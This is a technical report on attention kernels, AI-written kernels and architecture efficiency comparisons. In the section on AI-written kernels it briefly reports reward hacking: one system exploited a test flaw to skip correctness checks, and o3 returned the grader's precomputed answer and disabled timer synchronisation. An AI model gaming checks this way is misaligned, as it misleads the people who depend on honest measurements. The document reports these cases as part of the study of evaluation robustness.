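FlashAttention also made it harder for alternatives to compete with the standard Transformer. Researchers had already proposed many approximations to attention that needed fewer FLOP, but many of these ran no faster. Linear attention, which avoids comparing every pair of tokens, did save time. On a set of long-text tasks, it ran 2.3 times as fast as the standard Transformer, with about the same accuracy. FlashAttention made the Transformer 2.4 times as fast on those tasks, without any approximation. Linear attention could still be faster on much longer texts, and no one had written a comparable kernel for it.

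### Four versions on three generations of chip

Dao (2023) found in *FlashAttention-2* that the original kernel reached only 25 to 40 per cent of the A100's matrix peak, whereas a well-optimised matrix multiplication reaches 80 to 90 per cent. One FLOP outside the A100's matrix units takes as long as 16 inside them, so he removed some of the rescaling, which runs outside them. He also spread each text over more of the chip's processors and reduced the data they had to exchange. The new version was about twice as fast as the original.

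FlashAttention-2 did less well on the next chip, the H100, reaching only 35 per cent utilisation according to *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024). It made little use of the H100's ability to move data and multiply matrices in the background. Version 3 computes the softmax for one block while the matrix units work on another.

FlashAttention's fourth version is for Blackwell chips. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues explain in *FlashAttention-4* that these chips don't support the H100's matrix instructions, so engineers couldn't simply reuse the old kernel.

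| Version | Chip | Share of matrix peak | Reported speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2022) | A100 | 25–40% | 2–4× over standard attention |
| 2 (2023) | A100 | 50–73% | about 2× over version 1 |
| 3 (2024) | H100 | up to 75% | 1.5–2× over version 2 |
| 4 | B200 | up to 71% | up to 1.3× over Nvidia's own library, 2.7× over a kernel in the Triton language |

These shares cover the attention operation alone, in 16-bit arithmetic. The highest share has stayed between 71 and 75 per cent since version 2, because each new chip raised the peak and engineers had to redesign the kernel to keep up. The highest absolute rate rose from about 230 trillion FLOP/s on the A100 to 1,613 trillion on the B200.

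The lead of any one kernel doesn't last long. The blog post *FlashAttention-4* reports that its developers worked with Nvidia to bring their techniques into cuDNN, Nvidia's library, and that the latest cuDNN is about as fast as their own code. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) has since presented a kernel that is on average 7.3 per cent faster than the original FlashAttention-4 over 24 test cases. With a mask over later tokens, the case that matters for language models, the new kernel is 1.5 per cent slower in the forward pass but 8 per cent faster in the backward pass.

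### How exponentials became a bottleneck

A softmax needs one exponential for every score, and Nvidia's chips compute exponentials in a unit separate from the matrix units. The matrix units' peak rate more than doubled from the H100 to the B200, but the exponential unit in each processor still produces 16 results per clock cycle.

Zadouri and colleagues count the cycles for one tile of 128 queries and 128 keys, with vectors of 128 numbers. The two matrix products take 4 × 128³ FLOP. A B200 processor performs 8,192 matrix FLOP per cycle, so the products take 1,024 cycles. The tile also needs 128² exponentials, which take another 1,024 cycles at 16 per cycle. On an H100, with half the matrix rate, the products would take 2,048 cycles and the exponentials would still take 1,024. A kernel that did the two jobs one after the other could reach at most 67 per cent of peak on the H100 and 50 per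 cent on the B200.

Version 4 therefore works on two tiles at once, with the matrix units busy on one while the other goes through its softmax. It also moves 10 to 25 per cent of the exponentials to the general arithmetic units. To calculate 2ˣ, it splits x into a whole number and a fraction f between 0 and 1. Computers store numbers in binary, so multiplying by a whole power of two only means changing a few bits. For the fraction, the kernel uses a short polynomial:

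2ᶠ ≈ 1 + 0.6951f + 0.2276f² + 0.0771f³

The polynomial's largest relative error is about 0.009 per cent, far below the 0.4 per cent that rounding to 16 bits can introduce anyway. Version 4 also skips the rescaling in the running softmax unless the new maximum would change the scale by more than a factor of 256. The final division corrects for the skipped steps.

In the backward pass, the bottleneck is traffic between on-chip memory and the matrix units, which takes 3,328 cycles per tile, compared with 2,560 for the matrix products. The backward half of the kernel therefore needed a different redesign from the forward half.

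Nvidia's next chips have moved the bottleneck again. Hu (2026), in *Fast Polynomial Transcendentals for LLMs*, collects the company's figures. Blackwell Ultra doubles the rate of exponentials. Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, doubles matrix throughput per cycle and raises exponential throughput by a factor of two in 32-bit arithmetic and four in 16-bit. Applying those factors to the same tile gives the following estimates, which assume that the exponential rates are also per cycle:

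| Chip | Matrix products (cycles) | Exponentials (cycles) |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| B200 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 1,024 | 512 |
| Rubin | 512 | 512 in 32-bit, 256 in 16-bit |

The polynomial is therefore most useful on the B200, and engineers may want to drop it on some later chips. Nvidia changed its hardware to remove a bottleneck in the Transformer's softmax, but an architecture with few users is unlikely to get this kind of help.

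Large speed-ups for single kernels often shrink when measured over a complete training step. On the GB200, Hu found that replacing other functions in the model with short polynomials made the whole step 0.3 to 8.0 per cent faster. A further simplification of version 4's exponential ran 1.9 times as fast in isolation but sped up the whole step by only 0.08 per cent, because the exponential takes up so little of the total time.

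### How Mamba changed to suit the chip

Mamba is a linear recurrent model that Gu and Dao introduced in 2023 as an alternative to the Transformer. Like an LSTM, it has a memory of fixed size, but its update is simpler:

h(t) = a(t) h(t−1) + b(t) x(t), with output y(t) = c(t) · h(t)

The model calculates a, b and c from the current token. The factor a sets how fast the memory fades, b sets what enters it, and c sets what the model reads out. None of them depends on the previous memory, so a program can merge two steps into one step of the same form. It can merge neighbouring steps in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. This procedure, called a scan, processes 1,024 steps in about ten rounds.

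The scan solves the LSTM's waiting problem, but it multiplies and adds individual numbers, so it runs on the general units and leaves the matrix units idle. Gu and Dao wrote a custom kernel that keeps the memory on the chip and recomputes intermediate results, much as FlashAttention does. They reported that it ran 20 to 40 times as fast as a standard scan in PyTorch, the most common software for building neural networks. Someone who tested Mamba with ordinary PyTorch code would have found it too slow to be practical.

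In 2024, Dao and Gu changed the architecture itself. In the original Mamba, each entry in the memory fades at its own rate. Mamba-2 uses a single rate for all the entries in a head. The effect of token s on the output at a later token t is then

[a(t) × a(t−1) × … × a(s+1)] × [c(t) · b(s)] × x(s)

The fading factors are now ordinary numbers outside the product c(t) · b(s). A chip can therefore compute that product for all pairs of tokens in a block as one matrix multiplication, multiply each result by its fading factor, and then multiply by the inputs. This is nearly the same calculation as attention without the softmax. The model passes its fixed-size memory from one block to the next, so the total work still grows only in proportion to the length of the text. If every memory entry faded at its own rate, the factors would differ for each term in c(t) · b(s), and this single matrix multiplication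 would no longer work.

Dao and Gu reported that Mamba-2's replacement for Mamba's scan ran two to eight times as fast and allowed a memory at least eight times as large with little slowdown. To get the larger memory, Mamba-2 gave up some flexibility in how it forgets, but in their tests it predicted text about as well as Mamba.

Mamba-2's inventors altered its design to suit Nvidia's matrix units, which makes it harder to judge the underlying idea by comparing Mamba-2 with a Transformer. A model with separate fading rates and an equally large memory might learn more per FLOP, but it would be slow on current chips, and few people would pay to train a large one.

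### What a newcomer has to pay

The amount of kernel work depends on whether the architecture or the chip is new. A new architecture can reuse existing kernels for its ordinary matrix products and needs new ones only for its unusual parts. Those parts need a forward and a backward kernel for training, and another for generating text one token at a time. Serious users will also want versions that handle texts of mixed lengths, divide the work among many chips, and use low-precision numbers.

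A new chip needs kernels for nearly everything. Hammond, Markosyan and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs*, set out to cover PyTorch's basic operations on Meta's own AI chip. After they removed the operations that the chip or their tests couldn't handle, 568 remained. An architecture that also needs its own kind of chip would need kernels for these basic operations as well as its own specialised kernels.

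Some of the work has to be repeated for each family of chips. Dao and colleagues warned in 2022 that every new form of attention needed its own low-level kernel, that writing one took considerable effort, and that the kernel might not transfer to other GPUs. Even chips of the same generation can need separate kernels. According to *MpFA* (2026), attention kernels for the consumer version of Blackwell can't make full use of the data-centre version, which moves data to its matrix units differently.

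Published figures for the labour of writing kernels are hard to find. Author lists give a rough idea of team size, with five authors for version 1 of FlashAttention, one for version 2 and six for version 3. They don't show how many months each person spent or how many people at Nvidia helped. Release dates are a little more informative. Nvidia announced the H100 in 2022, and the version of FlashAttention written for it, version 3, appeared in July 2024, so even the best-known attention kernel took about two years to adapt to the chip. Dao is an author of all four FlashAttention papers and both Mamba papers, so Mamba had unusually good kernel support for a new architecture.

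Suppose, for illustration, that a new architecture needs five kernels on each of three chip families, and that each kernel takes a specialist four months. The work takes five person-years and costs $5 million at an assumed $1 million a year per specialist. If the kernels double utilisation, they save $50 million on a training run that would otherwise cost $100 million, so a large laboratory would recover the money on its first big run. A university group with a $50,000 experiment would save only $25,000. The cost of kernels is therefore unlikely to stop a company from adopting an architecture it knows is much better. It is more likely to stop people from finding out whether an architecture is better, because someone has to write good kernels before a large test is affordable.

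Better programming tools have somewhat reduced the work of writing specialised kernels. Zadouri and colleagues wrote FlashAttention-4 in a language embedded in Python, and it compiles 20 to 30 times as fast as the C++ code of FlashAttention-3. Faster compilation makes it easier to try many variants, but choosing which ones to try still takes expertise.

### Can AI write the kernels?

AI systems have become much better at programming, and writing kernels seems a promising task for them because a computer can check both a kernel's output and its speed. The difficulty is designing checks that a program can't get around.

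KernelBench, which Ouyang and colleagues released in 2025, tests whether a model can write faster replacements for 250 small PyTorch programs. A replacement passes if its outputs agree with the original's on a handful of random inputs. In the first tests, the best models matched or beat PyTorch's speed on fewer than 20 per cent of the tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested models on the same benchmark in early 2025. After it removed flawed tasks and let models make repeated attempts, the best model achieved an average speed-up of 1.8 times over the PyTorch baseline.

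*MultiKernelBench* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 285 tasks and three makes of chip. A kernel's output had to match the reference to within about 1 per cent on five random inputs. The baseline was fairly easy to beat because it was PyTorch in its default mode, without the compiler that can fuse operations.

| Chip | Best share correct on first try | Best share correct and faster than PyTorch |
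|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPU | 52.6% | 26.0% |
| Google TPU | 8.4% | 7.7% |
| Huawei Ascend | 2.5% | 1.1% |

The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do much better. The gap between chips may last longer, because Wen and colleagues attribute it to how much code for each chip the models had seen in training. Showing the models an example kernel of the same type helped a good deal, raising success on matrix multiplication for the Ascend chip from zero to between 24 and 35 per cent. AI assistance may therefore favour Nvidia's chips at first, which would help a new architecture that runs on them more than one that needs new hardware.

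Hammond and colleagues show that a model can also learn an unfamiliar chip from feedback. Their system, TritorX, writes a kernel, runs it on Meta's chip, and returns any error messages to the language model. The standard set-up allows at most 45 model calls per operation. Over several large runs, TritorX produced working kernels for 481 of the 568 operations, or 84.7 per cent. A kernel counted as working only if it matched a reference program on an ordinary processor in every test for that operation, and there were more than 20,000 tests in all. One pass over the full list takes a few hours. The result shows that AI can get a new chip running quickly, but it gives little evidence about utilisation, because the team aimed for correct kernels rather than fast ones.

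AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, uses a language model to modify programs repeatedly and keeps the variants that score best. Google applied it to code that was already heavily optimised, and reported that it made a matrix multiplication kernel used to train Gemini models 23 per cent faster on average, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. Google also reported a 32 per cent speedup for a FlashAttention kernel. The checks on that kernel included tests on random inputs and a review by human experts. According to Google, AlphaEvolve reduced months of engineering to days of automated experiments.

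By 2026, researchers were applying similar methods to attention on Blackwell. According to *AVO* (2026), which uses AI agents to direct an evolutionary search, improving on FlashAttention-4 takes detailed knowledge of the hardware, a broad search through different strategies, and repeated debugging. Hu used AI tools to help write the code for his polynomial kernels and run the experiments, then verified the results himself. His best gain, 8.0 per cent over the unmodified functions, was measured on a complete training step, so it is more informative than a larger speed-up on an isolated task.

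Some large reported speed-ups have turned out to be false. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that wrote kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch code. Outside users soon found that one kernel with a claimed 150-fold speed-up was about three times slower than the original. Sakana acknowledged that its system had found a flaw in the test's use of memory, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Later that year, METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model, when asked to write a fast kernel, produced a program that located the correct answer the grader had already calculated and returned it. The program also disabled the step that made the timer wait for the chip to finish.

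Hammond and colleagues guard against a simpler trick, in which the supposed kernel calls an existing PyTorch function. Their software scans each program for such calls and sends it back for correction if it finds any. Wen and colleagues note that some of the operations take only about two microseconds, so small apparent speed-ups may be measurement noise.

Even a kernel written in good faith can damage a model. Hu tried two sets of polynomial coefficients in the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, and both made it process prompts about 3.5 per cent faster. With one set, perplexity rose from 8.7 to 198, and with the other to nearly 300,000. The same kind of substitution did almost no harm in some other models. When a kernel uses approximations, someone has to test the whole model as well as the individual operation.

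A new architecture is fairly well placed to use AI-written kernels, because its inventors usually have a slow PyTorch version that can serve as the reference for correctness. If AI reduced the work on each kernel from four months to two weeks, the 15 kernels in the example above would take one specialist about seven months instead of five years. This saving is hypothetical, and there is little public evidence that AI can bring an entirely new operation to 70 per cent of a chip's peak. The same tools also speed up Transformers, so the new architecture's relative utilisation rises only if it gains more from them than Transformers do. These benchmarks also require a kernel to reproduce the original output, which rules out changes to what the model computes, such as the one that made Mamba-2 fast.

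## How much of the Transformer's advantage remains when operations are counted equally

Better kernels raise the number of FLOP a chip performs in an hour, but they don't change how much a model learns from each FLOP. To separate the two, researchers compare architectures at the same number of FLOP and ignore how long each run takes. If an LSTM needs ten days to perform 10¹⁷ FLOP and a Transformer needs one day, the comparison treats the two runs as using equal compute, so how well each architecture fits the chip doesn't affect the result.

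When operations are counted equally, the Transformer still has a large lead. In experiments on small models, the LSTM needed roughly 8 to 30 times as much compute to match it. Estimates for larger training runs range from about 7 times to more than 1,000 times, mainly because they rest on different assumptions about how the lead changes with scale.

### A gain that grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues write the gain from an improvement as a function of compute, f(C), because an improvement can save a larger share of compute in big training runs than in small ones. If the old method reaches a certain performance with C FLOP, the new one reaches it with C/f(C). Suppose f is 5 at 10¹⁶ FLOP and 50 at 10²⁰. The new method then needs 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to match the smaller run and 2 × 10¹⁸ to match the larger one. A laboratory that tested only at the smaller size would underestimate the gain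 at the larger size by a factor of ten.

Whether f grows depends on the slope of each architecture's scaling curve. Researchers usually measure performance by loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better, and loss tends to fall as a power of compute:

L − E = A × C^(−α)

E is the irreducible loss, which remains however good the model is, because text is never perfectly predictable. If two architectures have the same exponent α, one needs a fixed multiple of the other's compute at every scale. If the new architecture has a larger exponent, the multiple grows with scale.

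In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) classify the Transformer as a compute-dependent improvement, meaning one whose benefit grows with compute. They argue that attention has a large overhead, which is worthwhile only in sufficiently large models. They cite work on speech by Droppo and Elibol (2021), who found that LSTMs were more efficient than Transformers at small scales.

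### LSTMs and Transformers under the same conditions

To test the idea on text, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers of about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of about 1.6 to 20.5 million on 128-token passages from C4, a large collection of web pages. The LSTMs followed a strong 2017 recipe and had one recurrent layer, because adding a second made them worse. The comparison doesn't cover newer recurrent designs.

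For each architecture, the researchers tried eight learning rates (which set the size of each correction to the parameters) at 11 model widths, and used the results to choose a rate for every run. They counted FLOP with a software profiler. They subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the best results at 10¹⁶ FLOP and above.

The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for a modern Transformer. Ten times as much compute therefore cuts the LSTM's reducible loss by about 14 per cent and the Transformer's by about 19 per cent. This difference compounds with each further tenfold increase in compute.

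| Point of comparison | Extra compute the LSTM needs | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Reducible loss of 3.4 | 7.9× | Small-scale experiments |
| Reducible loss of 2.5 | 29× | Fitted curves, near the edge of the experiments |
| 2017 compute | about 77× | Extrapolation |
| 2023 compute (1.3 × 10²² FLOP), early Transformer | 352× | Extrapolation |
| 2023 compute, all improvements studied | 3,360× | Extrapolation plus published estimates |

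The total of 3,360 is the product of three factors, allowing for rounding. The first is the 352-fold gain from replacing the LSTM with an early Transformer. The second, 3.7, comes from a change in how developers divided their compute between model size and training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most of any extra compute on larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the amount of training text should grow as fast as model size, and named the model they trained this way Chinchilla. The third factor, 2.6, comes from smaller changes to the Transformer.

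The 352-fold gain is too low for a comparison of architectures alone, because Gundlach and colleagues' LSTM uses the best balance between model size and amount of training text, while their early Transformer follows the 2020 advice on that balance. Using the best balance for both multiplies the gain by 3.7, to about 1,300-fold.

The smaller changes helped less than expected. The researchers built a "retro" Transformer by undoing four later improvements, including the modern ways of encoding word positions and keeping numbers in a stable range. The modern Transformer was 1.33 times as efficient as the retro one, although multiplying the gains measured one at a time predicted 3.55. The retro model's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern one's 0.093. A Transformer close to the 2017 design therefore already had most of the advantage over the LSTM.

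### How far the curves extend beyond the experiments

The 2023 figures depend on extrapolating the curves very far. The largest LSTM run used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, by the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token. The fitted curve reaches a reducible loss of 2.5 only at roughly 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so even the 29-fold figure probably comes from extrapolation rather than from a trained LSTM.

The size of the gain also depends on whether the LSTM's or the Transformer's compute is held fixed. In the definition of f(C), C is the old method's compute, but the published exponents reproduce the 2023 figures only if C is the Transformer's. The 1,300-fold gain then means that an LSTM would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match an early Transformer trained on 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which is eight orders of magnitude more than the largest LSTM in the study used. If the LSTM is the one trained on 1.3 × 10²² FLOP,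 the same curves imply that a Transformer could match it with roughly 1/200 as much compute.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, lead author of the 2024 study of algorithmic progress, treats the length of this extrapolation as a serious weakness. He was discussing an earlier version of the paper, which extended its results by about five orders of magnitude. He worries that the way gains depend on scale could itself change with scale, so a straight line fitted to small runs may not hold for large ones. He still finds the result fairly persuasive, partly because other evidence suggests that some architectures scale better than others.

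The exponents' statistical error bars are at most ±0.001, but they cover only the scatter of points around the line. Gundlach and colleagues tested the larger uncertainty by widening and narrowing the gap between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents by 25 per cent. When they fixed the curves to the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain for 2023 ranged from 485 to 35,860. A cruder version of the test, which also shifted the losses inside the measured range, gave gains from 17 to 2.16 million.

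A 25 per cent change in the gap is plausible, because it amounts to only 0.0065 and estimates of the Transformer's own exponent differ by much more than that between studies. Gundlach and colleagues cite values of 0.092 to 0.106 from one group and 0.154 from another, which used different text and a different tokenizer. Training both architectures on the same text removes some of this variation, but nobody knows whether the gap would be the same on other data. In earlier research, Hestness and colleagues (2017) and Bansal and colleagues (2022) saw little change in exponents between architectures, while Droppo and Elibol found steeper scaling for Transformers in their speech models.

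The 7.9-fold gain is the most secure of these results. It's reasonable to expect the gain to keep growing over the next few orders of magnitude, since it grew within the experiments. The figures of 352 and 3,360 are better read as extrapolations that assume both trend lines stay straight.

### Why other estimates range from 7 to 61

Ho and colleagues estimate that the Transformer's gain is equivalent to 7.2 times as much compute, with a 95 per cent interval from 3.3 to 45.7. The estimate comes from published results for 103 Transformers and 127 other models, mostly recurrent ones, not from new training runs. Using these results, they fitted a formula that predicts loss from a model's size, training data and year of publication. Adding a factor for Transformers lowered the predicted loss by 4.6 per cent. In their fit, loss falls so slowly with compute that the same reduction would otherwise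 take about seven times as much compute.

That factor is the same for small and large models, so the gain barely changes with scale, from 6.6 at 10²² FLOP to 7.2 at 10²⁵. Ho and colleagues also tried formulas that let the exponents vary, and these predicted unseen results about as well, so their data can't rule out a gain that grows with scale. Their comparison group also included state-space models and other non-Transformers, some of which may have benefited from later research. And the term for publication year could include part of the Transformer's contribution, because Transformers became common as other methods improved.

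Gundlach and colleagues credit Ho and colleagues with an estimate of 60 for the same transition, which looks like a contradiction. The likely source is a passage where Ho and colleagues cite a 61-fold gain from Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. That figure is for translation from English to French, and the baseline is Seq2Seq, an LSTM system from 2014. Seq2Seq took 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. The smaller of the original Transformers reached the same quality about 20 per cent of the way through a run of 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP:

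4.0 × 10¹⁹ / (0.20 × 3.3 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 61

Hernandez and Brown also compared the Transformer with GNMT, the LSTM system that Google introduced in 2016. Training GNMT took 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The larger Transformer matched its quality 68 per cent of the way through a training run of 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so it needed about one-ninth as much computation. Two years of work on LSTM translation, or simply a different quality target, made this gain nearly seven times smaller than the one in the earlier comparison.

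Sanderson and colleagues derive a range of 20 to 50 from the same translation results. The low end comes from comparing the smaller Transformer with a rival that took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the high end from comparing the larger Transformer with a group of convolutional networks that together took 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. The figure of 50 doesn't isolate the move from LSTMs to Transformers, because convolutional networks are a different architecture from LSTMs, and training several models to combine their answers uses a lot of compute for a small gain in accuracy.

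The translation figures have another problem that matters more here. Vaswani and colleagues estimated each model's operations, rather than counting them, by multiplying training time by the number of chips and an assumed speed for each type of chip. For the larger Transformer, 3.5 days on eight GPUs at 9.5 trillion FLOP/s gives 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The assumed speed is the same for every architecture, so if an LSTM left its chips idle half the time, this method would record twice as many FLOP as the LSTM performed, and the Transformer's gain would look larger. The 9, 20 and 50 therefore combine learning per FLOP with utilisation, and the 61 may too.

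That leaves two estimates based on the arithmetic the models required. Ho and colleagues estimate 7.2 and assume the gain is almost constant, while Gundlach and colleagues' curve starts near 8 and rises with scale. The two agree fairly well at small scale. At 2017 compute the curve reaches 77, above Ho and colleagues' interval, but the studies differ in baselines, data and assumptions, so the disagreement is weaker than it looks.

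### Whether the LSTM had a fair test

Researchers largely stopped studying LSTMs soon after 2017, while thousands worked on making Transformers train well. The field took years to work out how best to scale Transformers, and Gundlach and colleagues say other architectures might need a similar effort. They acknowledge they found very little published work on how to scale LSTMs. Part of the gap they measured could therefore come from the concentrated work on Transformers.

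The researchers found in one of their checks that a single setting can matter a lot. The LSTM recipe from 2017 used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to stop it from memorising a small dataset. On web text, with far more data than the model could memorise, dropout did harm, and removing it from one small LSTM lowered the loss from 6.5 to 5.9. On the paper's LSTM curve, that improvement would take about eight times as much compute. The conversion is rough, because the researchers fitted the curve to larger runs, but the factor is as large as the entire measured gap at a reducible loss of 3.4. They fixed this problem, but there could be others they didn't find.

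The researchers tuned the learning rate equally carefully for both architectures, but they took most of the LSTM's other settings from the old recipe. For example, they sent corrections back through only 32 tokens at a time in the LSTM, whereas the Transformer could learn from all 128 tokens in a passage. A longer span might help the LSTM, but Ho and colleagues note that the Transformer's advantage over recurrent networks may be larger on texts of more than 1,000 tokens.

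Transformer research has produced similar surprises. Researchers long believed that stochastic gradient descent, the simplest method for updating parameters, trained Transformers much worse than the more elaborate Adam. Srećković and colleagues (2025) then found settings with which it nearly matched Adam.

The retro Transformer is the best evidence that the gap isn't entirely due to the effort spent refining Transformers. If the lead came mainly from years of small refinements, undoing four of them should have reduced it by far more than a factor of 1.33. This doesn't settle the question, because the retro model still benefited from a modern optimiser, modern starting values and experience of what makes Transformers train reliably.

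Better tuning would stop the Transformer's advantage from growing with compute only if it improved the LSTM's exponent. If it instead made the LSTM eight times as efficient at every scale, the gap would disappear in the smallest experiments, but the 77-fold gain at 2017 compute would still be about 10-fold, and the 1,300-fold gain about 160-fold. Finding out whether tuning can improve the exponent would take large, expensive LSTM runs that few people have a reason to pay for.

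### Splitting the lead between learning and hardware

The Transformer's total advantage in a given amount of chip-time is its gain per FLOP, g, multiplied by its utilisation advantage, u. The second factor is 1/r, and a range of 3 to 10 is plausible from the roofline estimates for large LSTMs. Because the factors multiply, logarithms are the natural way to divide the credit:

hardware share = ln u / (ln g + ln u)

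With g = 77 and u = 3, the total advantage is 231 and the hardware share, measured in natural logs, is 1.10 / 5.44, or 20 per cent. With u = 10, the total is 770 and the share is 35 per cent. These percentages are illustrative, because the 77 is an extrapolation to 2017 training runs and the utilisation range comes from estimates for the much newer H100. In 2017, before matrix units were common, u was probably smaller.

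The choice of g changes the result as much as the choice of u:

| Gain per FLOP | Hardware share if u = 3 | Hardware share if u = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 7.2 (Ho and colleagues) | 36% | 54% |
| 77 (Gundlach and colleagues, 2017 compute) | 20% | 35% |
| 1,300 (Gundlach and colleagues, 2023 compute) | 13% | 24% |

Speed tests give a little evidence about u. Mixed-precision training does most of its arithmetic in 16-bit format, which lets a V100 use its matrix units, while ordinary 32-bit training does not. In Nvidia's tests, switching from 32-bit to mixed precision made a translation Transformer about 4.3 times as fast. For GNMT, which consists mostly of LSTM layers, Nvidia reports that the switch cut training time by a factor of 2.7 on 16 V100s. The switch therefore helped the Transformer about 1.6 times as much. The comparison is rough because the models differ and one was measured in tokens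 per second, the other in time to finish training. It also shows only how much the switch widened the Transformer's lead, not how large the lead was before. The range of 3 to 10 therefore remains an estimate.

Even exact measurements wouldn't give a single correct share, because higher utilisation allows larger runs, where the Transformer's gain per FLOP is bigger. On Gundlach and colleagues' curves for the LSTM and the retro Transformer, each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies this gain by about 2.1.

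When u is 10, the total advantage is 770. If the Transformer had used the chips as poorly as the LSTM, it would have performed a tenth as many FLOP in the same time, and its gain would have been 36 instead of 77. Losing the hardware advantage would thus have cut the total from 770 to 36, a factor of 21. By this method, hardware fit accounts for 46 per cent of the lead on a logarithmic scale. The first method gave 35 per cent because it multiplied the LSTM's speed by 10 before adding the better architecture. When u is 3, this method gives 27 per cent and the first gives 20 per cent. Both are valid ways of dividing the same total, and they differ by the part that exists only because the Transformer both learns well and runs fast.

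Hardware fit also affected how much compute companies bought. Ho and colleagues suggest that their estimate could be too low if the Transformer made it easier to use large amounts of compute productively. The calculation above holds the number of chips and the training time fixed, but developers greatly increased both after 2017. They might have done so more slowly if extra chips had spent most of their time waiting for the next token. In that case, some of the progress that appears to come from spending would be due to the architecture's fit with the hardware, and no comparison at equal FLOP can measure that contribution.

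### What architecture has added since 2023

Gundlach and colleagues' analysis includes no improvements after 2023. They illustrate how a lead over the LSTM can keep growing even when nobody invents anything, using a series of Transformers with the same design and ever more compute. The design's gain grows by about 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a constant factor of 2 when measured against ordinary Transformers. A forecaster who treated the 63 per cent as the pace of new ideas in architecture would badly overestimate that pace.

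The models in that example use mixture of experts, probably the most important recent change to the Transformer. It replaces part of each layer with many alternative blocks, or experts, and uses only a few of them for each token, so the model can have far more parameters without needing more FLOP per token. Gundlach and colleagues assume, based on earlier studies, that this roughly doubles efficiency at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) argues that this is too low, citing one study that estimates a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that estimates a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. In both studies, the gain grows with compute. The estimates are far apart, but if either is right, the Transformer family has had a second large improvement that small experiments would miss.

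Better training data may have contributed more than either. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared one public training recipe and one public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an openly documented Transformer from the research institute Ai2, and included changes to optimisers and training schedules as well as architecture. The datasets ranged from about 9 billion tokens of pages that Reddit users had linked to, to a much larger and more carefully filtered collection. Patel and Han trained small models using different combinations of recipe and dataset. They compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy sets of questions rather than their losses, because losses on different datasets aren't comparable.

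At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data matched the oldest data's score with 12 times less compute, a gain of 1.51 times a year. The newest recipe gave a gain of only 3.7 times, or 1.24 times a year. Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, since adding a fixed effect for each explains 88 per cent of the variation in scores. But using both together improved efficiency by only about 15 times over six years, or 1.57 times a year, while multiplying the separate gains would give 44 times. Gundlach and colleagues also found that combined improvements delivered less than the product of their separate gains.

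These results are compatible with a large gain from the Transformer. Every recipe in the study was a Transformer, so the 3.7 figure doesn't include the gain from replacing the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same dataset, so their results don't include any gain from better data. Both studies found that later changes to the Transformer made a fairly small difference in small models. In their latest revision, Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge, citing Patel and Han, that newer datasets could matter more than older comparisons suggested.

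Patel and Han's ranking may not hold at the scale of leading models. They point out that small models have little capacity to waste on poor text, while a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. Forethought similarly cites a study in which filtering helped at low compute but did harm once compute was high enough. Some improvements to recipes could instead matter most in large models or on long texts. One reader commented on the article that a measure closer to prediction error would have been a better test than question-answering. Prediction error would avoid some of the noise in the test scores, but the researchers would have had to choose which text to predict, and that choice could favour one dataset over another.

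Patel and Han also warn against taking 3.7 as the full value of work on models. They think this work mainly made larger amounts of compute usable, by keeping big training runs stable and reducing memory and communication demands. A comparison at equal FLOP leaves out much of that benefit, as well as improvements that only make answering users cheaper, such as sharing keys and values between attention heads.

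Many recent changes to architecture are of this type. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge writes that developers mostly scaled up models and data from 2022 to 2024 and made bigger changes to architecture afterwards. His examples are Google's Gemma 3n and DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention. DeepSeek's method compresses the stored keys and values, which can make a model much faster at generating long texts even if its loss for a given number of training FLOP hardly changes.

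## How rival architectures perform on the same chips

Compressing the stored keys and values makes attention more efficient, but the store still grows with every token. Linear recurrent models replace it with a fixed-size memory. In the best controlled tests so far, hybrid models that combine linear recurrent layers with attention have matched or beaten similar Transformers. In one test at 7 billion parameters, the hybrid apparently got 1.5 to 2 times as much out of the same chip-time. But the designers of nearly all these models first made them run as matrix multiplication, so the results are weak evidence about architectures that can't run that way.

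### What a fixed memory saves and loses

Doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons in full attention and doubles the number of keys and values stored. In a linear recurrent model, it only doubles the work, and the memory stays the same size.

*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the memory used by single layers of a model with about 7 billion parameters. For a text of 32,768 tokens, an attention layer with 32 heads stores 537 MB of keys and values. The linear recurrent layer stores 1.1 MB however long the text is, which is what the attention layer needs for about 67 tokens.

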